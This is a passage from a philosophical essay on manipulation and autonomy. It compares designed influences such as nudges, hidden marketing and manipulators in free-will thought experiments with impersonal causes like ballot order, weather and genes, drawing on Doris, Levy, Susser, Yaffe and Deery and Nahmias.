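One could say that Jones subverts the voters' reason instead of bypassing it. Gorin considers several meanings of "subvert". It could mean causing a state of mind that stops someone from reasoning properly, as when a man who doesn't want to see a play sets off his companion's compulsive urge to go home and check the stove. But a manipulator can also use a flaw that is already in the target's mind, without causing any such state. In another of Gorin's cases, a doctor wants a ninety-year-old patient, Ms. Jackson,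 to stop demanding an expensive treatment that 90 percent of patients survive. He tells her, truthfully, that 10 percent do not, and she decides it is too risky.

Perhaps subverting reason only means preventing it from doing its job, whoever is responsible for the flaw. Ms. Jackson's case fits this definition, because she would have chosen the treatment if the doctor had given her the same figures the other way round. But Gorin points out that a doctor could use the same trick to help a severely depressed patient choose what she thinks best on reflection. Gorin thinks this would still be manipulation, even though the trick would do some of what her depression prevents her reason from doing.

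Ms. Jackson's case also shows that the doctor's intention adds little to the effect on her reasoning. If she had instead read a hospital leaflet that happened to give the death rate, the same flaw could have led her to the same decision.

### Being first on the ballot

The philosopher John Doris thinks that undesigned influences of this kind seriously threaten agency. His lead example is ballot order. Candidates at the top may gain several percentage points, although hardly anybody would say, "I'll vote for her because she's first on the ballot" (Doris 2018, *Précis of Talking to Our Selves*). A voter might believe that she chose a candidate for his promises when in fact his place on the list tipped her decision. Her preferences and judgment then seem to have played no part in it.

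Doris calls such a cause a defeater, meaning a psychological cause of what someone does that she would not recognize as a reason for doing it if she knew about it. He argues that a person is not exercising morally responsible agency when a defeater is present. Ordinary temptation usually doesn't involve a defeater. A man who eats a doughnut against his better judgment knows what attracted him to it and can regard the taste as a reason for eating it.

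The skeptical argument Doris builds on this is that we can't confidently rule out a defeater for any particular act, and so are never justified in treating the act as an exercise of agency. The argument doesn't require defeaters to be common, and Doris says nobody knows how often they occur. He also says it would survive if the ballot effect turned out not to exist, because psychologists have documented many similar effects. But Doris himself rejects the conclusion. He thinks people can be responsible agents without knowing accurately why they act, partly through talking things over with each other.

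May's *A Limited Skeptical Threat* (2018) objects that the argument for general skepticism is too broad for the science to establish its conclusion. That may be right, but the comparison between designers and chance requires only some cases in which a feature nobody planned bypasses people's judgment. A ballot order drawn by lot seems to be such a case.

A well-known version comes from Australia, where voting is compulsory and voters have to number all the candidates. Some number them from top to bottom, which Australians call a donkey vote. By one estimate, donkey votes make up 0.7 percent of the total, which is enough to decide some seats. They are an imperfect example of what Doris describes, because a voter who numbers straight down the page out of boredom or protest knows what she is doing. The description best fits voters who sincerely think that the first candidate is better, but the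 data on ballot order are totals, so they don't show which voters these are.

### Levy's reply

Neil Levy thinks Doris and many others have misdescribed these cases. His main subject is nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that predictably alter people's choices without removing options or changing incentives much. Critics complain that nudges bypass reasoning, and defenders often admit it. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, Levy (2019) argues that both sides are wrong, because well-designed nudges present reasons to mechanisms whose function is to respond to such reasons.

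He counts a mechanism as part of reasoning if its proper function is to respond appropriately to considerations for or against something, whether or not the person is conscious of it. He suggests that people treat an option as recommended when someone has put it first, made it the default or otherwise made it stand out. Following a recommendation is often rational. A diner who orders the dish at the top of the menu because the restaurant seems proud of it is still reasoning.

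One of Levy's examples is an experiment with lung specialists. When the researchers described a patient and asked whether to order a CT scan, 54 percent said yes. When they told other specialists that someone had already ordered the scan, 71 percent let it go ahead. The researchers attributed the difference to an irrational bias in favour of leaving things as they are. Levy replies that another doctor's decision to order a scan is evidence that the patient needs one. This is convincing, because a specialist who ignored a qualified colleague's decision would be reasoning worse.

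Ballot order is a harder case for Levy. Election officials usually list candidates alphabetically or by lot, so being listed first isn't a recommendation. Levy admits that it is not a good reason to vote for someone, but says that a reasoning mechanism may be misfiring. Similarly, a voter can reason from false information, and we don't say that the lie bypassed her reason.

This reply depends on what counts as reasoning. In *Nudges in a post-truth world* (2017), Levy suggests that a process is part of reasoning if it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation, either in general or in a particular domain. He expects evolved mechanisms for handling information to pass this test, because natural selection tends to weed out those that make us reason badly. He admits that a mechanism may help only in the domain it evolved for, and that it is often hard to say where that domain ends. We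 did not evolve to read ballot papers, so a habit of trusting whatever others put in front of us may be close to useless in a polling booth, even if it was useful in a small group.

In *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, Douglas draws a related distinction between seeing a recommendation and recognizing one. Someone might take every receipt she finds on the pavement to be a tip about where to shop. Occasionally somebody has dropped a receipt for that purpose, but she doesn't recognize the tip, because she would have seen one even if nobody had left it. To recognize recommendations, a person has to be reasonably sensitive to whether anyone is making them.

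The evidence that people have this sensitivity is weak. There is some evidence that people see defaults as recommendations. But Douglas cites a study by Kroese and colleagues in which moving healthier food to a more noticeable place was equally effective whether or not the researchers disclosed why they had moved it. Only 3 of 91 participants later identified the move correctly. People seem to have been responding to where the food was rather than to a recommendation, since one might expect a recommendation to have a stronger effect once people knew that it was one.

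Levy could say instead that people are sensitive to the reasons themselves, and that perhaps a salad display works best on those who need to eat better. Douglas answers with an imaginary prison where staff spray a thirst-inducing hormone into the cafeteria because the prisoners drink too little for their health. The prisoners know about the spray but can't avoid it. Thirst is a fairly reliable guide to when people should drink, so if this kind of sensitivity is enough to give someone a reason, some drugs give people reasons too. Most of us would not say that the staff were treating the prisoners as rational agents.

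Levy is probably right about the doctors and wrong about the food. Some nudges give people evidence, and others work whether or not there is any evidence to give, so we have to look at how each nudge works before deciding whether it bypasses reason.

### A rigged ballot and a random one

The disagreement between Doris and Levy matters less for our question than it might seem. Suppose an official in one district draws the names by lot and a candidate called Reyes comes first. In the next district, an official who sincerely thinks Reyes is the best candidate secretly puts her first. Voters in the two districts see identical ballot papers and respond in the same way. The order bypasses their judgment in both districts if Doris is right, and engages it in both if Levy is right. Levy's account is slightly more favorable to the official who cheated, because he really is recommending Reyes. The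 voters in his district have a complaint against him, but not that he bypassed their reason more than the lottery did.

Bypassing could still make designed influence worse on average, if designers bypassed reason more often than impersonal causes do. A company that can't persuade Nora with arguments has a motive to influence her in ways that bypass her reason. But a company can also choose to give her accurate information and let her think about it, while a gene or a fever can't give her an argument. If we ranked influences only by how much they bypass reason, impersonal causes might well rank as worse.

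This ranking would also miss the designer's ends. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that people can reason well while someone nudges them, because many of their rules of thumb are good and they can set a rule aside when they see a better way to reason. He worries that a designer can arrange things so that people guide themselves toward her ends by their own competent reasoning, which he thinks uses one part of their autonomy to undermine others. If he is right, the company could have undermined Nora's autonomy without bypassing her reason. A fever could not have done so in this way, because it has no ends for her to serve.

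## Does it matter that the influence is hidden?

If a company can steer Nora through her own competent reasoning, the problem may be that she doesn't know about it. Suppose she read a magazine article about burnout among city lawyers, and a friendly stranger at a sailing club told her how pleasant life on the coast is. The company paid for the article and sent the stranger. Nora sensibly weighed what she read and heard, but she would also have wanted to weigh the company's part in it.

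Influence is covert when the person influenced does not notice, and could not easily notice, how it works or what it is for. Several philosophers think manipulation threatens autonomy because it is covert.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum 2019) gives the best-known version of the view that hiddenness matters. It defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, are both open. A clerk held at gunpoint, for example, knows why he is emptying the till. A person who knows that someone is influencing her can take that into account when she decides. If she doesn't know, she may pursue ends she hasn't chosen, or act for reasons that are not authentically hers.

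The political theorist Alan Ware proposed something similar almost forty years earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the target of manipulation does not know or understand how the manipulator affects her choices. In *The Concept of Manipulation*, Ware (1981) allows that we may approve of the result, and that the target may even want to be kept unaware, but he thinks we still judge the process badly because it prevents her from acting as a self-determining agent.

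Alan Strudler, in a stricter formulation that the Encyclopedia also quotes, describes manipulation as changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works only because she is unaware of it. Experimenters can test whether an influence fits that description by telling people about the chain and seeing whether the influence still works.

### A hidden mechanism and a hidden aim

When a cafeteria manager puts fruit at eye level, the aim may be obvious, but the mechanism is hidden because few customers notice how the fruit's position affects them. *On the concept of political manipulation* (Whitfield, 2022) mentions a lobbying group that prints its marketing to look like utility bills. Anyone who opens the envelope understands why people open utility bills, but the envelope conceals the sender's aim.

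Hiding how an influence works seems less serious than hiding who is behind it and why. Smokers who see a diseased lung on a cigarette packet may know nothing about the psychology of disgust, but they know roughly who put the picture there and why. If the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the pictures, hoping that smokers would drink instead, the pictures would affect smokers in the same way, but smokers who found out would rightly feel manipulated.

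Radim Bělohrad treats a hidden aim as essential to manipulation, claiming that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from her real ones. On Whitfield's definition, a manipulator tries to make his target want, intend or do something other than what he takes her will to be, and he uses methods that obscure his intentions toward her and make them deniable. On either view, Nora can know that the stranger at the sailing club is encouraging her to move and still be manipulated, because she takes his encouragement for friendliness.

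### Nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips

Influence doesn't have to be hidden for most people to call it manipulative. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the method nor the aim, and neither do adolescents who press a friend to smoke. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, describes a mother who objects to a trivial decision of her daughter's by recalling how hard it was to raise her. The daughter sees through this at once but gives in anyway.

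Ware would not call this manipulation. He discusses a parent who says he knew what his cunning child was up to but couldn't really do anything else. Ware thinks the child may have blackmailed the parent but did not manipulate him, and that the parent says "manipulated" to excuse himself. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly guilt-trip or tempt others have usually tried to hide what they are doing and failed. That may be true of the mother but is hard to believe of the teenager.

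Bělohrad avoids the problem by classifying open cases as coercion. Cohen answers that an adulterer could then escape all blame by showing that he had been openly seduced, which would be a laughable defence in court. Bělohrad also suggests asking whether the manipulator could be fully explicit about her intentions, rather than whether the victim sees through them. Cohen replies that a guilt trip consists in acting hurt, so a mother who only announces that she could act hurt hasn't yet guilt-tripped anyone. He adds that doctors can tell patients their pills are placebos and still see an effect. The placebo is a poor example of manipulation, since the doctor hides nothing and the patient agrees to take the pill, but the reply about the mother seems right.

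Whitfield requires only that the manipulator be able to plausibly deny his intentions. The mother, for example, can say she was just remembering old times. This condition fits much political speech. Fus-Holmedal (2025) argues in *Linguistic Plausible Deniability* that several manipulative devices share this deniability, including dogwhistles, phrases that sound innocent to most listeners but carry a second message to a few. But the teenager couldn't plausibly deny wanting the phone, and the nagging still works.

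So manipulation does not have to be covert. This is mainly a point about what the word "manipulation" means, and it leaves open whether hiding an influence damages autonomy. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue in reply to Susser and colleagues that someone can be manipulated while being fully autonomous, and that researchers have to test whether a manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy.

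### Most causes of desire are hidden anyway

Nora may never learn that she inherited a solitary temperament, or that her fever changed her tastes. If not knowing about a cause were enough to undermine autonomy, genes and moods would undermine it constantly.

Susser and colleagues imagine a man who has struggled all his life with a bad habit, which one day disappears. He is glad, but also confused and suspicious. They use this example to argue that even a kindly manipulator harms people by making them opaque to themselves. But if a small stroke had removed the habit, he would be just as opaque to himself.

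They do require the hiding to be intentional. They argue that people know many causes of their experience lie outside their awareness, and allow for this, but do not expect other people to be secretly meddling with their decisions. This explains why Nora would feel played by the company and not by the fever, but it is less convincing as an account of what she lost. A cynic who assumes everyone is always secretly trying to influence him would have no expectation to violate, and it would be odd if that alone protected his autonomy. If a hider makes an influence more damaging to autonomy, it should be by changing what the target can do about it.

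One possible reason hiding matters is that someone who hides an influence can respond to discovery. Suppose Nora begins to wonder why she keeps seeing articles about the coast. If the cause is a fever, she can read about fevers and ask her doctor, and her inquiry won't change the illness. But if the company is the cause, it can stop the articles and rely on the man at the sailing club instead. Online platforms make this easier because, as Susser and colleagues point out, they rearrange what each user sees in real time and keep learning from how she reacts.

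This difference matters for self-control because it makes Nora less able to find and revise the sources of her own desires. But some designers lack this advantage. If the company went bankrupt the week after its campaign ended, nobody would be left to hide what it had done, and she could investigate the campaign's influence as easily as the fever's. Some impersonal causes have nearly the same effect as an active designer. A smoker who sees through one excuse for a cigarette often thinks of another, although nobody is plotting against him. An influence is harder to escape when it shifts in response to being noticed, which is common with active designers and rare elsewhere.

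The other possible reason is that people may not guard against an interest that is hidden from them. Nora knows that estate agents want to sell houses, so she asks them about damp. She might not think to ask if she didn't know they had an interest in the sale. The weather has no interests, so people don't need to guard against it in this way.

If she spends four weekends by the sea and all four are sunny, she may wonder whether the coast is sunny on 80 percent of weekends or only 40 percent. If she chose the dates without looking at a forecast, four sunny weekends out of four are sixteen times as likely on the first hypothesis as on the second (0.8⁴ is about 0.41, and 0.4⁴ about 0.026). If the company checked the forecast and invited her only when it was good, she would have had four sunny weekends under either hypothesis, so they are almost no evidence for one over the other. She saw the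 same weather in both cases, so by hiding its part in choosing the dates, the company kept from her the fact she needed to interpret it.

I would be wrong, though, to suppose that only a seller can do this.

Nora might visit only in August because the courts are quiet then, and form an equally false idea of the climate. But she can guess that August is unusual, whereas a seller who wants to mislead her will look for things she doesn't think to check.

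People sometimes need protection from impersonal influences too, such as the weather. In *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore telephoned people on sunny and rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported less satisfaction on rainy days, but not if the interviewer had first mentioned the weather. The study was small, and Lucas and Lawless found no reliable effect of this kind in data from over a million Americans (*Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?*, 2013). If the original effect was real, learning about an impersonal cause gave people the same protection as learning about a salesman.

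### What happens when people are told

If hiding an influence removes a defence against it, disclosing it should restore that defence and weaken the influence. Researchers have tested this mostly with defaults, the options people get if they do nothing.

George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records which treatments someone would want if she became too ill to say. The form had a preselected default that favoured either prolonging life or relieving discomfort. The researchers told some participants about the default before they chose, and told the others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The default continued to influence choices in both groups. Because the directive was hypothetical, participants may have had little reason to resist the default.

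In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Bruns and colleagues let laboratory participants give real money to reduce carbon emissions. Setting a default amount raised what they gave. The researchers told some participants that the default might influence them, others what its purpose was, and others both. These disclosures correspond closely to revealing the mechanism, the aim, or both. None of them significantly changed the effect of the default. This is consistent with the study by Kroese and colleagues, in which the food display worked equally well with a sign explaining it.

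Experiments on AI-written messages have given similar results. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the labels, even though more than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it. Boissin and colleagues (2025) had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with a chatbot that argued against it. The conversation reduced their confidence in the belief about equally whether the researchers introduced the chatbot as an AI or as a human expert.

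Labels do matter for some judgments. In experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that labeling headlines as AI-generated made people rate them as less accurate and less worth sharing, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. Labels may matter more for headlines than for arguments because a headline gives readers little to go on except trust in whoever wrote it, while an argument gives them reasons they can assess.

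### If disclosed influence works just as well

These results count against Strudler's formulation, at least for defaults. If a default still works after people have read a description of it, unawareness is not the only reason it works.

They are less damaging to Susser and colleagues, who can say that disclosure changes whether a choice is the person's own, even if it doesn't change what she chooses. Someone who knows about a default and keeps it may have decided she is happy with it, or she may have wanted to resist and not known how. The average effect would look the same in both cases, but disclosure would have given her back much control only in the first.

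Some evidence suggests that knowing about an influence is not enough to counter it. In *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016) found that disclosing defaults did little to weaken them, but asking people to spell out their own preferences did weaken them. Susser and colleagues themselves warn that notifying people of manipulation does not neutralize it, because people also need to know who is manipulating them, how and why. A label that identifies an AI as the writer does not disclose who commissioned the message or what they want from the reader, so the labeling experiments barely test whether hiding that aim matters.

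Bruns and colleagues disclosed the aim of their defaults, and secrecy seems to add little to a default's effect on what people choose, so it is hard to blame secrecy for whatever control they lose. It would be rash to extend this to Nora, who had two years of contact with people whose interests she didn't know. Telling a laboratory participant that a default is meant to help the climate gives her no reason for suspicion, but telling Nora who was paying the man at the sailing club might have ended the friendship.

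## Does a designer control the result in a way that chance cannot?

If the company that made Nora want the coast had owned ski lodges instead of seaside houses, it would have spent those two years trying to make her want the mountains. An illness other than the fever might also have given her different tastes, but not because anyone was trying to produce them. Several philosophers argue that this difference makes designed influence special, because a designer controls what we become, while nature only causes it.

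### Causing and controlling

Daniel Dennett drew this distinction in *Elbow Room* (1984). According to the Danny Reviews review of the book, he argues that most of the fuss about free will comes from bogeymen, imaginary powers that could interfere with us in a deterministic universe. One such worry is that if the past causes everything we do, it controls us. Dennett answers by defining control as the ability to bring a thing into whichever of its normal states the controller wants. The pilot of a model aircraft controls it because she can make it climb, turn or land as she likes. A gust of wind may push the aircraft harder than she does, but it doesn't control the aircraft because it has no aims. On this definition, nature also causes us to be as we are without controlling us.

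In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) again separates causation from control, using the examples of remote control and ballistic trajectories. A gunner causes a shell to land where it does, but she can't steer it once she has fired. He takes autonomy to be a powerful but vulnerable ability to control oneself. In an exchange with the philosopher Gregg Caruso, quoted in Philosophics' *Moral Responsibility* (2022), he denies that factors beyond our control ultimately make us what we are, except for unfortunate people who never became autonomous while growing up. He thinks the difference between them and everyone else is obvious "once you divorce the idea of control from the idea of causation".

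A critic of the company can point to a real difference between Ernie, whom the goddess Diana designed to steal a wallet, and Bernie, who steals one after an ordinary conception. Diana could have made Ernie return the wallet instead, and nobody had such a choice about Bernie. But it doesn't follow that Ernie controls himself any less than Bernie does. An airline and a pilot both control where a plane goes. The critic still has to show that Diana's control reduced Ernie's control over himself.

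### The monarch's prisoner

Gideon Yaffe argued in 2003 that manipulators take something away from the people they manipulate. In his main example, as De Marco and Cyr present it, someone shuts a child in a dark room from a very early age and conditions him to be so docile that he will never try to overthrow a certain monarch. Another child suffers the same confinement and conditioning, but only through misfortune, and grows up equally docile.

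Yaffe thinks the difference is what would have happened if the conditioning had begun to fail. Suppose the monarch's prisoner had started to wonder why anyone should obey a king. His captor would have noticed and put him back on course. The unlucky child, with the same doubts, would have strayed and become a different sort of person. Yaffe says the captor is tracking the prisoner's pattern of response to reasons, meaning which considerations the prisoner recognizes and acts on. As a result, in Yaffe's words, "fewer lives are available" to the prisoner than to the unlucky child.

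The captor must also be able to make the correction. Yaffe describes a monarch who is determined to prevent any rescue but has too little control over his servants to stop one. In Yaffe's view, this monarch does not undermine the child's freedom, because his determination does not close off any lives to the child.

Many manipulators in the free will debate don't monitor their victims. De Marco and Cyr point out that the psychologists who gave Sally a murderer's values could die as soon as they had finished, and Diana could die as soon as she had made the zygote, yet their victims would seem no freer. If tracking requires continued monitoring, it can't explain these cases. The best reply is that a skilled planner can do her tracking in advance. Diana foresaw everything that might divert Ernie and designed him to allow for it, so she doesn't need to intervene later. This seems right, but it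 only works for planners with great foresight. If the company had gone bankrupt halfway through its campaign, Nora could have drifted back to her old tastes.

Being ready to intervene is not enough either. In a type of case Harry Frankfurt made famous, a neuroscientist secretly monitors a man's brain and will force him to make a certain choice if he is about to choose anything else. The man makes that choice on his own, and the neuroscientist does nothing. Few lives were available to him, but many philosophers hold him responsible because he would have deliberated in the same way without the neuroscientist. Yaffe can avoid this problem by requiring that the manipulator actually intervene, as the manipulators in his examples do. But then a shortage of available lives can't fully explain what manipulation does to its victims.

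### The source of an act

In 2017 Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed a more exact account of the same idea. They ask whether an act has its source in the agent or in someone else, and they answer with a theory on which one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. Using terms from Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, their method applies to Ernie's theft as follows:

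1. Treat Ernie's decision as one variable and what he does with the wallet as another. Imagine changing the decision alone, without changing its usual causes or the circumstances. If he had decided to return the wallet, he would have returned it, so his decision is a cause of what he does.
2. Ask how many different changes to the decision would lead to matching changes in the act. This is the *reliability* of the relation. An expert sharpshooter's choice of target predicts where the bullet will go, whatever target she chooses. A novice who hits the bullseye by luck would probably have missed any other target.
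3. Ask how well the relation would hold up if the circumstances changed. This is its *stability*. A shot to the heart and a shot to the leg can both kill someone who is far from a hospital, but many changes, such as a passing doctor, would save only the person with the leg wound.
4. Compare all the earlier causes of the act in these two respects. The source of the act is the one with the strongest relation to it, although causes can tie.

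Suppose that Ernie decides to keep the wallet, but then his sister texts him that she has landed on Mars, and he is so proud that he forgets about the wallet. His decision would not then have led to the theft, but Diana's still would have, because she would have foreseen the message and made a slightly different zygote. Her decision is therefore more stably related to the theft than his, and Deery and Nahmias conclude that she is the source of the theft.

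Bernie's theft also has causes that go back before his birth. But if the circumstances had been different, nothing in the distant past would have made him steal anyway. The source of his theft is his own decision. We can see the difference between the two thefts only by asking what would have happened in other circumstances.

Diana's powers may be impossible. Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, argue that perfect prediction would be impossible in a world with laws of nature like ours, even if determinism were true. According to De Marco and Cyr, they also think that a manipulator who can't predict perfectly can't form the right kind of intention. De Marco and Cyr answer that people carry out long-term plans all the time without perfect foresight, and can control others without it. The account can apply to real manipulators only if this is right. The company doesn't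 need to foresee every text message Nora will receive, as long as it can usually recover from a setback.

### A hundred childhoods

Some natural causes are also hard to divert. Imagine a hundred slightly different childhoods for Nora. She breaks her arm in one, has a different teacher in another, and moves house in a third. If only undirected causes are at work, she grows up wanting to live by the sea in 30 of them. If her mother wants her to love the sea and corrects her whenever she drifts toward something else, she ends up wanting it in 95. Suppose instead that her mother does nothing, but Nora has a powerful gene that makes her want the sea. (No known gene does anything so specific.) She again wants it in 95.

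The mother and the gene are equally robust causes of Nora's desire. Undirected causes give her some other desire in 70 of the childhoods, and either the mother or the gene reduces that number to 5. If manipulators undermine autonomy because they leave fewer lives available, the gene undermines it just as much.

Yaffe has an answer to such cases. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation cases in free will and moral responsibility, part 2*, report that he divides natural forces into two groups. A force that works like a tracking manipulator undermines freedom for the same reason. If a force tracks nothing, he sees no problem in saying that the person is still free. A gene might belong in either group. Perhaps nothing in Nora's upbringing affects what the gene does, in which case nothing is tracking her. Or her development may correct deviations, as a child's body does when it catches up on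 growth after an illness. Yaffe would then have to count the gene as a threat to her freedom, and tracking would no longer be unique to designers.

Deery and Nahmias face the same problem. Tierney and Glick quote their example of someone who walks past a person in need while a lawnmower is running nearby. Deery and Nahmias say that if the noise is more strongly related to her behaviour than anything in her mind is, the noise is the source of her behaviour, and her responsibility may be reduced. By the same reasoning, a strong enough gene could be the source of Nora's move to the coast.

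The mother and the gene do differ, because only the mother's influence depends on an aim. If she had wanted Nora to love the mountains, and had been equally good at producing that desire, Nora would have wanted the mountains in about 95 of the childhoods. A different gene might also have made Nora love the mountains, but what anyone wanted would have had no effect on which gene she got. Dennett's definition captures this difference, because it requires a controller to be able to produce whichever result it wants.

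A cause can also depend on an aim without being robust. Suppose the mother is clumsy, and her efforts raise the number of childhoods in which Nora forms the desire only from 30 to 35. Nora's desire then depends a little on what her mother wants, but Nora has far more room to turn out differently than she would with the gene. If she cared only about having that room, she should prefer a clumsy designer to a powerful gene.

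The robustness of an influence affects how easily Nora could have turned out differently, and it may also affect how easily she can change now. Robustness is therefore relevant to self-control, but natural causes can be as robust as a designer's influence. Only a designer makes her desires depend on someone else's aim. This clearly reduces her independence from others, but it is much less clear that it makes her less able to examine or revise what she wants.

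### The boss and the assassin

Tierney and Glick's main criticism of Deery and Nahmias is that reliability and stability can favour different people. A mafia boss hires an assassin to kill an enemy, and the assassin poisons the man's dinner one Thursday evening. Her decision is more reliably related to the murder than the boss's, because she could have chosen many other times and methods, and each choice would have changed how the man died. The boss's decision is more stably related to it, because if she had failed, he could have hired someone else. Since neither decision is ahead in both respects, the account seems to imply that neither is the source of the murder, and so that neither person is responsible for it, which is absurd.

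There are several ways to repair the account, but each creates a problem. If a cause needs to be ahead in only one respect to count as a source, the boss and the assassin are both sources. But Ernie then becomes a source too, because his decision is just as reliably related to the theft as Diana's, and the contrast with Bernie disappears. Another repair gives priority to stability. Tierney and Glick object with the case of a culpably distracted driver who hits a pothole and crashes. The pothole may be more stably related to the crash than his distraction is, but he is obviously responsible.

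The most natural repair is to let people be sources to different degrees. The boss and the assassin can then both be sources of the murder, perhaps one more than the other. But Ernie's decision is related to his theft exactly as reliably and stably as Bernie's is to his, so they are sources to the same degree. Unlike Bernie, Ernie has someone, Diana, who is more of a source of his theft than he is, but this doesn't make him any less of a source. One could insist that the sources' shares must add up to 100%, so that Diana's share reduces Ernie's. Tierney and Glick reject this because several people can each be fully responsible for something they do together.

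This objection matters even more for autonomy than for responsibility. Considered on its own, Ernie's control over what he does is as good as Bernie's. Deery and Nahmias have shown that Diana has more control over what Ernie does than he has himself, and a person might well mind that. But this is a fact about his relation to Diana, and showing that it makes him worse at governing himself would take a further argument.

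### Intentions, creativity and tools

Other philosophers focus on the designer's intention instead of comparing causes. Robyn Waller argued in 2014 that a person deserves less praise or blame for an act if another agent effectively intends him to do it and intervenes to bring it about. She makes an exception if he intentionally got that agent to intend it. In the weaker of her two senses, an intention is effective if what the agent intends happens because of it. These conditions apply to Ernie but not to Bernie.

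But taking a friend's advice can also reduce a person's blame. Suppose Carl has sworn off snacks, and a friend notices that he is cranky and suggests a chocolate bar. If Carl eats it, he deserves less blame than if he had thought of it himself. Waller can say that the reduction is very small, but then she has to explain why Ernie's is larger. She suggests that Diana intends much more than the friend does, since Diana's design dictates everything Ernie does. De Marco and Cyr reply that Diana might care only about the theft and be indifferent to the rest of Ernie's life.

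Eric Barnes (2015) thinks that manipulators take away creativity. He argues that a person is fully free in doing something only if, in at least one nearby possible situation, he acts in a way that his community has not communicated to him. Diana counts as part of Ernie's community because she directly shapes his development. She had the idea of the theft first and gave it to him, so he could not have come up with it himself. De Marco and Cyr doubt that making a zygote communicates anything. The requirement also seems too strict. Parents who teach a child to tell the truth have the idea first and intend her to learn it from them, and she would probably have done so in most of the nearby ways her childhood could have gone. It would be strange if this made her honesty less free.

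For Marcela Herdova (2021), Ernie is less free because he is Diana's tool. She lists six typical signs that one person is another's tool:

- The user intentionally, covertly and without consent ensures that he acts in certain ways.
- She has a vested interest in his doing so.
- Without her intentional efforts, he would not have acted in those ways or had the psychology he has.
- If she had wanted him to do something else, he would have done it.
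- She bypasses his rational faculties, or arranges them or his situation to suit her ends.
- He has no similar influence over her.

None of these signs is necessary, but enough of them together can reduce or remove a person's freedom. The fourth is dependence on an aim, which Herdova sensibly treats as one element among several. De Marco and Cyr object with the case of Carl, in whom a manipulator produces mild urges through subliminal messages. Carl can easily resist the urges, yet he shows every sign except the third. If the list ignores how strong the influence is, he may count as more of a tool than some people whose whole character a manipulator has replaced.

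In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff (2025) makes a more radical claim about Pereboom's first story, in which neuroscientists press a button just before Professor Plum deliberates about murder. Buckareff argues that Plum does not exercise intentional agency at all. He starts from a familiar problem in the theory of action, that a person's intention or desire can cause the right movement in the wrong way. In Donald Davidson's example, a climber wants to let go of his rope to be rid of the man hanging from it, and this desire so unnerves him that he loosens his grip unintentionally.

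Sometimes an intention causes the intended movement in the wrong way because another agent intervenes. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a man's intentions and decides to produce exactly the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. The man's body moves as he intended, but whether it moves is up to the neurophysiologist. Buckareff thinks that direct manipulation blocks Plum's agency in the same way, and that ordinary deterministic causes don't, because they involve no second agent. He adds that a device could also block agency if it acted as its designer's proxy, carrying out the designer's intentions.

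Peacocke's neurophysiologist acts after the man has formed an intention, whereas Pereboom's neuroscientists act before Plum has started to deliberate, so the two cases are not very close. The point about devices also raises a problem, because if a device undermines agency by standing in for its designer, Pereboom's undesigned machine should leave Plum's agency intact, even though the same things happen in his brain. In any case, Buckareff limits his claim to direct manipulation, so it does not cover Nora, who resigned from her firm intentionally and without anyone intervening in her brain.

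### When the manipulator's plan goes wrong

A manipulator can fail to get the intended result, or get it by luck. De Marco and Cyr use such cases to test views that focus on manipulators. Most of their cases are variations on Sally's story, and they expect anyone who excuses the original Sally to excuse the people in these versions too.

In one case, the psychologists mean to manipulate a woman called Hallie but have the wrong address, so they alter Sally instead. Sally then murders her neighbour George. Nobody intended Sally to kill anyone, so Waller's and Barnes's conditions don't apply to her, and most of Herdova's signs are missing. It is also doubtful that anyone was tracking Sally in Yaffe's sense. The best reply is to admit that nobody controlled her and say that something else, such as bypassing, excuses her.

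In another case, the psychologists get the right woman, Sally, and she kills George as planned. A second neighbour, Henry, sees her disposing of the body, so she kills him as well, which the psychologists neither intended nor foresaw. This is again a problem for Waller, Barnes and Herdova, who tie the excuse to what the manipulator planned. Yaffe has a good reply. The psychologists were tracking how Sally responds to reasons, not a particular act, and killing a witness fits the pattern they gave her. But this reply does not cover a case from De Marco and Cyr, in which the surgery goes so badly wrong that Sally joins a travelling theatre troupe instead of killing anyone, because nobody was tracking her development into an actress.

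Deery and Nahmias might answer that a cause can be the source of an unintended result. De Marco and Cyr offer them the example of a man who washes the dishes without knowing that this uses up the hot water for someone else's shower. He may well be the source of her cold shower. This reply works best when the result is fairly stable. It works less well if Henry only happened to glance through Sally's window at the wrong second, because the psychologists' decision is then a poor predictor of his death.

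Luck can also produce exactly the result the manipulator wanted. Twenty years before he operates on Sally, an inexperienced neurosurgeon tries to turn Nelida, an equally kind woman, into a killer. He succeeds by luck, and Nelida murders her neighbour. Most of his next patients die, and the survivors have odd symptoms, such as an obsession with petting penguins. The surgeon could not have corrected a mistake, so he was not tracking Nelida. Her decision is also more reliably and stably related to the murder than his is. So the case is a problem for Yaffe and for Deery and Nahmias. Waller can handle it, because the surgeon's intention was effective in her weaker sense. But she would lose this advantage if she added a skill requirement to stop a friend's advice from counting as manipulation.

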